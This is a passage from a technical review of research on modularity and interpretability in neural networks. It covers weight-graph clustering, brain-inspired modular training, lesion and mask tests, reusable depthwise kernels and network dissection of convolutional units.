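They then trained networks with a reward for a high C, usually with four groups of equal size chosen arbitrarily in advance. On CIFAR-10, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could recognise each class. These circuits contained on average 61% more weights in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. Having fewer weights, as in Zhang's pruned transformers, cannot alone explain the clustered network's smaller circuits. The reward acts against only 1,024 of the 271,424 weights, less than 0.4%,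 and removing all of them could not have shrunk the circuits so much, so the rest of the network must have changed too. However, the groups were no more specialised than those in ordinary networks.

The experiment in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) clustered only fully connected layers, in a network that begins with a few convolutional layers. Its circuits are therefore evidence about an MLP that receives its input from convolutional layers, and provide little evidence about filters.

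The penalty's effect on accuracy is also unclear. Golechha and colleagues saw no overall drop in performance in most of their experiments, although one language model, trained on chemistry questions, got worse. Rossigneux and Haroun tested the same kind of penalty in a larger network on 100 classes from ImageNet and report that it reduced accuracy. They prefer not to penalize the weights and instead define a module by the inputs that activate it. Their method trains groups of neurons to compete for each image, and its accuracy stays within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. A network trained this way may have useful modules that don't appear in its weight graph.

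### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

In the brain, long connections take up space and energy. Neurons in an ordinary artificial network have no positions, so their connections have no length to penalise. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark give neurons positions and apply the distance penalty described earlier as a way to encourage localised weights. They call the full method Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT).

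BIMT places the neurons of each layer along a line and adds a wiring cost to the loss:

wiring cost = λ Σ |w| · (A·|x − x′| + y)

Here x and x′ are the positions of the two neurons that a weight connects, y is the fixed distance between layers, and λ again sets the strength of the penalty. Setting A to zero gives the ordinary L1 penalty, and a larger A increases the penalty on sideways connections. For images, the researchers arrange each layer as a flat sheet instead of a line, so neighbouring pixels stay neighbours.

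Gradient descent alone can get stuck with long connections. To replace a strong long connection with a short one, it would have to weaken the first while strengthening the second, and the network might make more errors along the way. BIMT therefore also swaps the positions of neurons about every 200 training steps, when doing so reduces the penalty on connection length. To save time, it tries swaps only for the neurons with the largest total weights.

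In the four-node example, put a and d at position 0 and b and c at position 1, and let A = 2, y = 0.5 and λ = 1. The two weights of 4 then have length 2.5 and the two weights of 1 have length 0.5, so the penalty is 2 × 4 × 2.5 + 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 21. Swapping c and d makes the strong connections short and the weak ones long, which reduces the penalty to 9. The network still computes the same function, and its n-cut is still 0.4 because the n-cut doesn't depend on where neurons are. Swapping only helps later steps of gradient descent, which can shrink the weak connections now that they are penalized more heavily.

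The method worked well on small problems with a known structure. One network had to compute two formulas, the first using only the inputs x₂ and x₄ and the second only x₁ and x₃. BIMT split it into two separate parts, one for each formula. Another network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three parts, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare the parts to voters in a majority vote, but this seems doubtful because a majority vote should survive the loss of one voter. More likely, the network adds up partial evidence from all three parts.

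On MNIST, BIMT lowered accuracy only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%. It also removed the connections to pixels at the edge of the image, which are always black. The resulting diagrams are much easier to follow than those of dense networks, but they can look cleaner than the networks are, because line thickness depends on the size of the weight and the smallest weights are too thin to see. The exact structure also depends partly on chance. In the addition task, random changes of about one millionth to the starting weights led to quite different connections in the last layers, although the main parts stayed in mostly the same places.

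In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) trained MLPs on MNIST in five ways to test which parts of the method help. Nainani then searched each MLP for a circuit that detects circles, by comparing 8s with 3s, and for another that detects straight lines. The output error in the table is the gap between the circuit's output and the full network's.

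| Training method | Output error, circles | Output error, lines | Edges left in circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.9 | 7.1 | 13.7% |
| L1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 4.5% |
| L1 and swaps | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.7% |
| L1 and distance | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8% |
| BIMT (all three) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4% |

The L1 penalty accounts for most of the gain from BIMT, although BIMT has the best figure in every column and Nainani concludes that it gives the best circuits. For straight lines, the difference between L1 alone and BIMT is well within the margin of error. Penalizing distance seems to reduce the number of edges further, though part of that reduction is probably the counting effect from the previous section. Swaps added little and raised the memory needed for training by almost half. The search for circuits was only about 2% faster than in the dense network.

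A penalty on distance makes connections short but does not necessarily create groups. The blurring filter above has only short connections and a low n-cut wherever the boundary goes, but it has no natural groups. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) therefore trains networks that learn to make decisions by trial and error with a distance penalty, then finds modules in a separate step. Liu, Gan and Tegmark tested BIMT only on small problems and left a comparison with convolutional networks for later. They suggest combining BIMT with convolution, because convolution keeps connections local at the input and BIMT could do so deeper in the network.

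### Same function, different groups

A more basic problem is that rescaling a ReLU neuron, as described earlier, changes the weight graph but not the network's output.

If we add a second layer of weights to the four-node example, c and d become hidden ReLU neurons and e and f are the outputs. If the weights ce and df are 4 and cf and de are 1, the best split into two groups is {a, c, e} and {b, d, f}, which has an n-cut of 0.4. Each group is a path from one input to one output.

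Rescaling neuron c by 10 changes its incoming weights to 40 and 10 and its outgoing weights to 0.4 and 0.1. The n-cut of the original groups rises to 0.56, and the best division is now {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, with an n-cut of 0.41. Both inputs are in one group and both outputs in the other, so the clustering no longer shows the two paths. The best score barely changes, but the new groups would lead to a different interpretation of the same function.

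Training often limits this problem. Weight decay and L1 penalties are both lower when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are of similar size, so either would push the rescaled neuron back towards its original weights. Without such a penalty, the loss is the same for both versions. Researchers could also rescale every hidden neuron to a standard size before building the graph, for example by giving its incoming weights a norm of 1. All rescaled versions of a network would then have the same graph, but another choice of standard size could produce different groups. Multiplying every weight in the graph by the same number is harmless, because it leaves the n-cut unchanged.

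Rotation can hide groups completely. Before the rotation in the earlier example, the network's first layer connected each input to its own hidden unit, which gives an n-cut of 0. After the rotation, all four weights have the same size, and the best n-cut for that layer is 1. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) therefore looks for modules among directions in a layer's activity as well as among neurons. It tests whether some rotation, or a more general linear change, separates the activity into independent parts, then removes the parts to check that the separation is real.

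Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat all of these as cases of one problem, which is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. They identify three further sources of this freedom in trained networks: activations in a layer that are weighted sums of each other, gradients reaching a layer that are related in the same way, and ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same examples. They propose describing a network in a form that stays the same when the weights change in these ways, and looking for modules in that description. They also give a heuristic argument that modular networks should have more of this freedom than others, because the weights in each module can change without affecting the rest.

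## Whether connected groups of neurons do separate jobs

A network has functional modularity if separate groups of its neurons do separate jobs. The weight graph alone can't show this, because it records how strongly neurons affect each other but not what they compute. To test for functional modularity, researchers have to run the network, usually with some neurons removed.

### One function, two divisions of labour

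A small hypothetical network shows that neither kind of modularity implies the other. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and no nonlinearity. Its two jobs are to output the sum and the difference of the inputs.

In the "early" version, the hidden neurons do the arithmetic. One computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂, the other computes h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and each passes its result to its own output. Setting h₁ to zero ruins the sum but leaves the difference unchanged, and setting h₂ to zero does the opposite, so the two neurons do separate jobs. But all four weights in the first layer have the same size, so that layer's best n-cut is 1, as in the rotated network of the previous section.

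In the "late" version, the hidden neurons only copy the inputs (h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂), and the outputs compute the sum and difference. The first layer splits into two unconnected parts, with an n-cut of 0, but setting either hidden neuron to zero makes both outputs wrong.

The two versions give the same outputs for every input. Their complete graphs are mirror images, so both have a best n-cut of 0.67. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish a network whose hidden neurons do separate jobs from one whose hidden neurons share jobs.

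### Lesions and their controls

A lesion test removes a group of units from a trained network and records what the network can no longer do. One lesion is rarely enough to show that the group is specialised. Suppose that removing a group lowers accuracy on 8s by 30 percentage points and on 1s by 2. The group may be specialised for 8s, or 8s may be harder to recognise, so that any damage affects them more. If removing another group lowers accuracy on 1s by 30 points and on 8s by 2, the difficulty of 8s can't explain both results. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, and *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* describes it as their gold standard for showing that two functions rely on separate machinery.

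The damage from removing a group also needs a baseline, since removing any 30 neurons from a layer may hurt the network's performance. The usual control is to remove random groups of the same size from the same layer, because larger groups tend to do more damage and a network may depend on some layers more than others.

Researchers also have to choose what to replace the removed activity with. Zeros and average values can both give the rest of the network inputs unlike any in its training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar inputs and not from the loss of the group. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore mainly replaces a neuron's activity with its value on an alternative input. In a check of all three methods on one language model, removing neurons associated with a domain always hurt that domain more than removing neurons associated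 with another. The alternative input did the most damage because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

A harmless lesion proves little. As with the duplicate edge filters described earlier, another group may be able to do the same job.

### Importance and coherence

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough test of whether clusters in the weight graph do separate jobs. It starts from an idealised network in which the overall task needs every sub-task, and each group of neurons performs just one sub-task that no other group performs. Removing a group from such a network should do a lot of damage (importance), and the neurons in a group should respond to related things (coherence). A computer can measure both without a person having to guess the sub-tasks.

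They divided each network into 16 clusters (32 for ImageNet networks), using the spectral clustering of *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, and then split each cluster by layer. For comparison, they also clustered neurons by how closely their activity was correlated. Importance was the drop in accuracy when they removed a group. They had three measures of coherence:

- how unevenly the accuracy drop fell on different classes
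- how strongly a single artificial image, optimised for the purpose, could excite the whole group
- how confidently the network assigned that image to one class

They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. The real group therefore has a rank from 1 to 20, which they turned into a percentile p between 0.025 (more important than all 19) and 0.975 (less important than all 19). They combined the percentiles of a network's n groups into one number, the Fisher statistic:

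F = −(1/n) Σ ln p

If the real groups were no different from random ones, F would average 0.98. The logarithm gives great weight to low percentiles. For example, if two groups in a network rank first and two rank last, F is (3.69 + 3.69 + 0.03 + 0.03)/4 = 1.86, almost twice the chance value, although the average percentile is exactly 0.5. A high F therefore means that unusually many groups have very low percentiles, but the typical group may not.

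To compare the typical group with random ones, Hod and colleagues averaged 2x/(x + μ) over all groups, where x is the damage from removing the real group and μ is the mean damage from removing its random groups. This average is 1 if removing real and random groups does equal damage. The table gives results for groups found from the weights of the whole network. An asterisk marks values of F significantly above chance.

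| Network | Importance, F | Importance, typical group | Coherence by class damage, F | Coherence by single image, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13* | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32* |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29* | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50* | 0.68 | 2.12* | 1.46* |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54* | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72* |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42* | 0.93 | 1.13 | – |

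In every row, unusually many groups were important. But in three of the five networks, removing the typical group did less damage than removing random neurons. In most of the networks tested, a single image could excite more of the groups than chance would predict, so the neurons in those groups seem to respond to related features. Those features rarely corresponded to whole classes. Only the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 had unusually many groups whose removal affected some classes much more than others, and even in that network the typical group was less class-specific than a random one.

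A group of neurons can have a clear job that is unrelated to the classes. Hod and colleagues trained MLPs on images of two narrow digits side by side, where the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. Almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, more so than random groups did. A person can understand a job like reading the left digit, but a test based on the ten possible answers could easily miss it.

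On MNIST, the weight-based groups look more specialised in the MLPs than in the convolutional networks, but this is weak evidence about architecture. When the groups are found from activity instead, the order of the importance scores reverses, with 1.46 for the MLPs and 1.73 for the convolutional networks. The groups in the convolutional networks were also much smaller, because those networks had only 192 channels to divide into 16 clusters, compared with 1,024 hidden neurons in the MLPs.

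Clusters might also be important merely because they collect neurons that duplicate each other. Hod and colleagues think this doesn't fully explain their importance, partly because clustering by activity, which should find duplicates better, didn't reliably give more important groups. They present the method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, but it doesn't identify what a group does.

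### Learning a mask for each job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started with a job and looked for the weights that do it, whereas clustering starts with groups and then tests what they do. They froze a trained network and trained an on-off switch for every weight, using only examples of that job, much as Zhang later did for nodes. The weights that stay on are enough for the job. Inverting the switches removes exactly those weights, which shows whether the network's other jobs need them.

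They worked with weights because two jobs can share a neuron without sharing the weights that do the computing. In their view, a neuron can do little more than pass signals along. The clustering studies are limited because they have to put each neuron in one group, even if two jobs share it.

One network learned to add or multiply two numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only the addition weights of a fully connected network and gave it multiplication problems, it tended to add instead.

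Another network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The next table shows the accuracy of the fully connected version.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those used for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Those used for c + d | 92% | 21% |

This is a clear double dissociation, but both jobs are addition, which the network had learned twice in separate places. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether two jobs share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the jobs are. Separate groups may therefore differ only in the inputs they are connected to. Someone who has explained one group might have to analyse the other from scratch, only to find the same algorithm.

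They also tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more that each left out one class, keeping the output-layer weights that the missing class needed. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only slightly on the others. Without the aeroplane weights, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

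The masks pick out weights that serve a particular class, wherever they are in the network, whereas clustering finds well-connected groups without using class labels. Class-specific weights can exist without forming a cluster, which may explain why Hod and colleagues found so few class-specific groups in similar networks. The masks may also exaggerate the separation. A search over switches can produce behaviour that the full network never had, as Drori's circuits showed, and training a mask without aeroplanes gives some reward for suppressing the answer "aeroplane".

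### How separate the groups have to be

Structure and function develop together as a network trains, so it is hard to say whether one causes the other. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the structure in advance. Its networks have two modules of 25 neurons, with dense connections inside each module, and each module sees a different MNIST digit. Which digit the network has to output depends on whether the two are both odd, both even or one of each. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and receive from the other module only whether the other digit is odd or even.

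The researchers varied p, the fraction of the 625 possible connections from one module to the other that were present. Their measure of structural modularity was

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which runs from 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other to 0.5 when they are completely separate.

Three methods were used to measure specialisation. The first trained a new classifier to identify each digit from one module's activity. If the classifier gets the module's own digit right every time and the other digit right 55% of the time, when guessing would be right 10% of the time, the module scores 1 − (0.55 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.5. The second method removed a module, and the third tested how similar a module's activity was across images that shared one digit.

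All three gave similar results. Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. A Q of 0.4 still leaves about 69 connections in each direction, enough to carry much more than one bit, while a single connection in each direction gives a Q of 0.498. The researchers' 2021 preprint, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, reached the same conclusion, using weight masks as one of its measures.

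These modules were far more separate than the clusters in ordinary networks. At a Q of 0.4, only 10% of a module's connections lead out of it. In the most clusterable digit and clothing networks of the previous section, a random step left its group 43% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because only the second takes connection weights into account and the number of groups differs. Still, if the more separate modules specialised only weakly, there is little reason to assume that the clusters in ordinary networks specialise.

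Specialisation was also stronger when the modules had fewer neurons or connections to spare, and weaker when both modules saw both digits or when the two digits were often the same. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) gives some support to the result on scarce resources. In that study, penalties that encourage sparsity produced smaller and more task-selective subnetworks than an L2 penalty did, although the tasks also shared some computation.

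A module's job could even change while the network was running. When only one digit had appeared, the module for the other digit began to specialise in the visible one. A lesion test that gives one score per module would average over such changes. These are toy networks, though, and larger ones might specialise more readily.

### Clustered networks and class labels

Golechha and colleagues tested the same question in networks trained with a reward for forming separate groups. They ran two lesion tests on the four groups in a CIFAR-10 network. They turned off every group except one to see whether that group was sufficient for recognizing a class, and turned off only that group to see whether it was necessary. One group was sufficient for ships, and another was both sufficient and necessary for trucks.

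Groups in the network trained without the reward also specialised in different classes, so this result is weaker evidence of success than it looks. The researchers seem to have changed their minds because of this comparison. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, the 2024 workshop version by Golechha, Cope and Schoots, reported that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. The 2025 paper still reported smaller circuits but concluded that the modules did not bring the expected benefits for interpretability.

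The groups failed to specialise even though they were structurally separate. In the language model Pythia-70m, training with the reward raised the share of squared weights inside four groups from 0.24, about the chance level, to 0.97. Yet a single group usually could not make a correct prediction by itself, whether or not the model was trained with the reward. In Gemma, another language model, groups hardly specialised by type of chemistry question, with or without the reward.

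Golechha and colleagues suggest they may have looked for jobs at the wrong level of detail. This fits the results of Hod and colleagues, whose groups were coherent for visual features but seldom for classes. For example, a group that detects wheels would help identify both cars and trucks, so a test by class would make it look unspecialised.

Rewarding specialisation directly seems to work better than rewarding separate weights. Rossigneux and Haroun made groups of neurons compete for each image, and only the winner processed it. One training penalty favoured a clear winner, and another kept all the groups in use. Neither penalty used the labels, but related classes still went to the same group about three times as often as chance would predict. In a version trained with every group active, the groups developed similar preferences but came to depend on each other, so they were of little use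 alone. A group's preference for certain images is therefore not enough to show that it does a job independently.

### Jobs without neurons of their own

A lesion test can miss jobs that a network does separately, because the lesions may remove the wrong things. In the late version of the sum-and-difference network, each job needs both hidden neurons. Replacing h₁ and h₂ by (h₁ − h₂)/2 and (h₂ − h₁)/2 removes the direction in which the two neurons rise together. The sum becomes zero and the difference stays correct. Removing the direction in which one neuron rises as the other falls spares the sum. The two jobs are therefore separate, but they use different directions across both neurons rather than different neurons.

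*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* found the same thing in trained networks. The researchers trained recurrent networks, which process their input over several time steps, on 11 cognitive tasks. They then tried to separate two tasks that have little in common, using a score that is 0 when there is no double dissociation. Removing groups of neurons gave a score of 0.59 in networks with a smooth relative of the ReLU and 0.00 in tanh networks, where searching for a better grouping only raised the score to 0.08. Removing directions gave 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 when they did not.

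The same study separated content from artistic style in several image networks, including convolutional ones. In its main example, a transformer, sorting single units barely separated the two, while suitable directions worked well. In ResNets, the style part remained weak. These image results are less convincing than those on the cognitive tasks, because the researchers compared which images were similar in each set of directions and didn't test whether removing one set left the other job intact.

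Even for whole neurons, whether groups do separate jobs can depend on how researchers define a job. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compares methods that group neurons by what they take from the input with methods that group them by how they affect the output. Methods of the same type usually produced similar groups, but there was little agreement between the two types.

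### What a modularity score supports

If a network's n-cut is much lower than those of its shuffled copies, we can reasonably conclude that training arranged the large weights in groups. It also makes sense to study those groups first, since Hod and colleagues found that unusually many of them were important. But the results of Zhang and of Béna and Goodman show that we can't conclude from the score that the groups do different jobs.

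To test further whether the groups do separate jobs, researchers should name the jobs before looking at the results, then remove each group in turn and measure performance on every job each time. Removing a group should damage its own job much more than the others, and more than removing random groups of the same size from the same layer does. Researchers should also run the test on a network of the same architecture trained without any pressure towards modularity, because Golechha and colleagues would have drawn the wrong conclusion without that comparison.

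A test of Blazek and Lin's claim would compare their network with a gradient-trained one. Their procedure created each neuron to distinguish between clusters of examples, so those distinctions are the natural jobs to test.

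## Human-readable features in convolutional networks

Blazek and Lin report that the convolutional version of their network learns more explainable features than a convolutional network trained by gradient descent. The importance of this result depends on how readable the features of ordinary convolutional networks already are. Researchers have studied this for more than a decade, and their answers depend on whether they examine the weights or what the units respond to.

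### The first layer

In a convolutional network trained on photographs, many first-layer filters look like small striped patches, and others like blobs of colour. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) note that the striped filters resemble Gabor filters, which also describe the responses of cells in the brain's primary visual cortex.

A Gabor pattern is a wave that fades out away from its centre. If x runs across the stripes and y along them, one version is

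w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2s²) · sin(2πx/λ)

where λ is the length of the wave and s sets how quickly it fades. With s = 1.5 and λ = 6, the middle row of a 7×7 filter reads

0, −0.36, −0.69, 0, 0.69, 0.36, 0

On an evenly grey patch these weights cancel out, so the row adds nothing. If the left half of the patch is black and the right half white, the row adds 0.69 + 0.36 = 1.05. The filter therefore detects vertical edges with the dark side on the left. Replacing the sine with a cosine puts a positive stripe in the middle and negative ones on either side, much like the line detector from the first section. A colour blob has no stripes, and its weights are positive for one colour and negative for another over the same small area, so it responds to colour whether or not there is an edge.

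A person can read the filters in the very first layers of a convolutional network without running it. For this reason, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) left those layers out of their experiments with human participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

This method mostly fails from the second layer on, because the inputs are channels instead of pixels. If a deep layer applies the edge pattern above to a channel that responds to fur, the pattern detects the left edge of a patch of fur, but a viewer who sees only the grid of weights can't know that. Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure in random samples of grids from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, three ordinary convolutional designs.

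### Depthwise kernels

Many newer convolutional networks split each layer into two steps, an arrangement known as depthwise-separable convolution. The first step applies a single grid of weights, here called a kernel, to each incoming channel and keeps the results separate. The second step mixes them:

output i = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ · (Kⱼ ∗ Xⱼ)

Here Xⱼ is incoming channel j, Kⱼ is its kernel, ∗ means sliding the kernel over the channel, and mᵢⱼ is a single mixing weight. An ordinary layer with 64 incoming channels, 128 outgoing channels and 7×7 kernels has 64 × 128 = 8,192 kernels, or 401,408 weights. The depthwise version has only 64 kernels, which hold 3,136 weights, plus 8,192 mixing weights.

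The kernels of these networks have recognisable patterns at every depth. Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million trained 5×5 kernels and more than a million 7×7 kernels. They trained an autoencoder to compress each kernel into one number between 0 and 1 and then rebuild it. Varying this number produced a spectrum of rebuilt kernels, which the researchers divided by eye into about ten patterns. The most common is the difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one, which leaves a positive centre with a negative ring around it. Others are the same pattern with its signs reversed, edge-like and stripe-like patterns derived from it, and crosses.

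A 7×7 kernel counted as classified if it was close enough to one of the rebuilt kernels. The table gives the share of kernels classified in each of six networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Kernels classified |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2, tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2, huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| HorNet, tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| MogaNet, small | 83.4% | 78.9% |
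| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |

The test is fairly lenient. It ignores the overall size and average of the weights, so it effectively requires a correlation of at least 0.7 between the kernel and the rebuilt one. At 0.7, the pattern accounts for only about half of the variation among the kernel's weights (0.7² = 0.49). Babaiee and colleagues also say that more accurate models generally have a larger share of classifiable kernels, but the huge ConvNeXt V2, the most accurate of these six, has only the third-largest share. Training it on a larger set of images raised that share to 92.4%.

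The mix of patterns changes with depth. In ConvNeXt V2, the centre-and-ring patterns dominate the early layers, and almost all the common patterns in the last layer are crosses. The cause of the crosses is unknown. A sum of two Gaussian ridges at right angles looks similar to a cross, but the real crosses are stronger in the middle.

### Replacing thousands of kernels with eight

A kernel can resemble a known pattern without that pattern being what matters to the network. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) tested whether the patterns matter by removing kernels. They started with 50 rebuilt kernels as candidates and removed them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy the least. After a second round of the same search, eight were left.

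The researchers then replaced every kernel in a trained network with its closest match of the form a·f + b, where f is one of the eight patterns and a and b are numbers chosen for that kernel. For example, with a = 2 and b = 0.5, the pattern (−1, 0, 1) becomes (−1.5, 0.5, 2.5). Drawn as pictures, both would have the same light and dark areas. The networks in the table had no further training after the replacement.

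| | ConvNeXt V2, tiny | ConvNeXt V2, huge | HorNet, tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels in the original network | 6,624 | 49,632 | 11,488 |
| Original accuracy | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy with the eight patterns | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy with eight random patterns | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.96% |

Random patterns reduce the networks' accuracy to close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, while the eight chosen patterns preserve most of it. The HorNet result is especially useful because the search used only the tiny ConvNeXt V2. These accuracy results are much better evidence that the patterns describe what the kernels do than the classification shares are.

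Babaiee and colleagues also froze the kernels at the eight patterns and trained the constants b and the rest of the network from scratch. The tiny ConvNeXt V2 reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training, and HorNet reached 81.8% instead of 82.3%. The frozen kernels helped a lot on small datasets. With about 2,000 training photographs of flowers, one small ConvNeXt rose from 66.0% to 77.7%. The other layers might learn to compensate for poor kernels, so a run with eight random frozen patterns would show how much the particular shapes matter. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports that replacing fully learned kernels with idealised Gaussian-type filters gives results that are almost as good.

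Kernels learned on one task can even be reused on another. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) trained a ConvNeXt only on man-made objects, copied its kernels into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest of that network on natural objects. The second network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that learned its own kernels. Shuffling the copied kernels across layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, and repeating the kernels of the first three layers throughout the network did not lower it.

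The researchers present this as a challenge to the accepted view that deep filters are specialised. That view rests on a 2014 experiment in which copying deeper layers between the same two groups of classes hurt accuracy. But the 2014 experiment copied whole layers, including the weights that mix channels, whereas the new one copied only the kernels and retrained the mixing weights. When the researchers copied all 49 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, including the mixing weights, the network kept 92.5% of its original performance, but smaller ResNets kept much less. The experiments show that the spatial patterns are general, but give weaker evidence that the features are general too.

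Depthwise kernels are easy to read, but the same results suggest that they contain little information about what a unit detects. If a kernel from an early layer works equally well in a late one, its shape doesn't show whether the unit helps detect dogs or bicycles. Most of what distinguishes one deep feature from another must be in the mixing weights, and each of these is a single number that can't be viewed as an image the way a kernel can.

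### Matching units with labelled regions

Another way to explain a deep unit is to ignore its weights and find which parts of images activate it. Network dissection, the method that Frankle and Bau applied to pruned networks, does this automatically. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) based the method on Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts. The concepts range from colours, textures and materials to object parts, objects and whole scenes, and most of the labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept.

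The method runs the network on every image and records the unit's channel. It sets a threshold so that the unit exceeds it at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It then enlarges the channel to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. For each concept, it compares the marked area with the labelled area, using the ratio

IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

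which is short for intersection over union. The method adds up the pixels over all relevant images before dividing. If the best concept scores above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for it.

Suppose a unit's marked area contains 1,000 pixels, the images contain 4,000 pixels of wheel, and 400 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,600 pixels, and the IoU is 400/4,600 = 0.087, so the unit counts as a wheel detector even though 60% of its marked area lies outside any wheel. An overlap of 193 pixels would have been enough.

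The cutoff can also be too strict. If a concept such as sky fills 20% of the pixels and a unit's marked area is 0.5%, the IoU is at most 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if the unit responds only to sky. The researchers found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is better for comparing networks than for counting the interpretable units in one.

Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels for AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network, trained here to recognise places. They first identified the units for which people could agree on a description of the image patches that activated the unit most. For those units, raters then judged whether the automatic label and a description written by a person fitted the patches.

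| Layer | Units people could describe | Automatic labels accepted | Human descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% | 91% |

The last two columns cover only the units that people could describe. Of all units, about 20% in the first layer and a little over half in the fifth layer have an acceptable automatic label.

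Broden's labels fit the first layer worst, although that layer's weights are the easiest to read. Broden has labels for colours and textures but not for edges at particular angles, so a clear edge filter has no suitable label. A unit can therefore score low because the concept it detects is missing from Broden. The fifth layer's weights are very hard to read, but 114 of its 194 describable units respond to objects, for which Broden has 584 labels.

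### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues also tested whether training aligns concepts with individual units, which would justify labeling units one at a time. If instead every direction in a layer's activity were about equally interpretable, a random mixture of units would match concepts as well as a single unit does. Earlier researchers had reported this result for random mixtures.

To decide between the two, they applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, like the two-unit rotation earlier but in 256 dimensions. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, checked this by retraining the layers above.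 The network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

This is good evidence that the units of this network are special directions, and it is consistent with the argument that ReLU nonlinearities determine the choice of units. It doesn't prove that the units are the best directions, because a random rotation is a weak baseline and a careful search might find directions that match concepts better.

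Zhou and colleagues then compared architectures by how many different concepts had a detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But the layers differ in width, and a wider layer has more chances to match a concept. When they tripled the fifth layer of an AlexNet variant from 256 to 768 units, many more concepts had detectors, although accuracy hardly changed. VGG had the highest count per unit.

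Training also affected the detectors a network developed. Batch normalisation reduced their number considerably. The researchers suspect that it lets the network rotate its features more easily during training. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input.

### Circuits behind a feature

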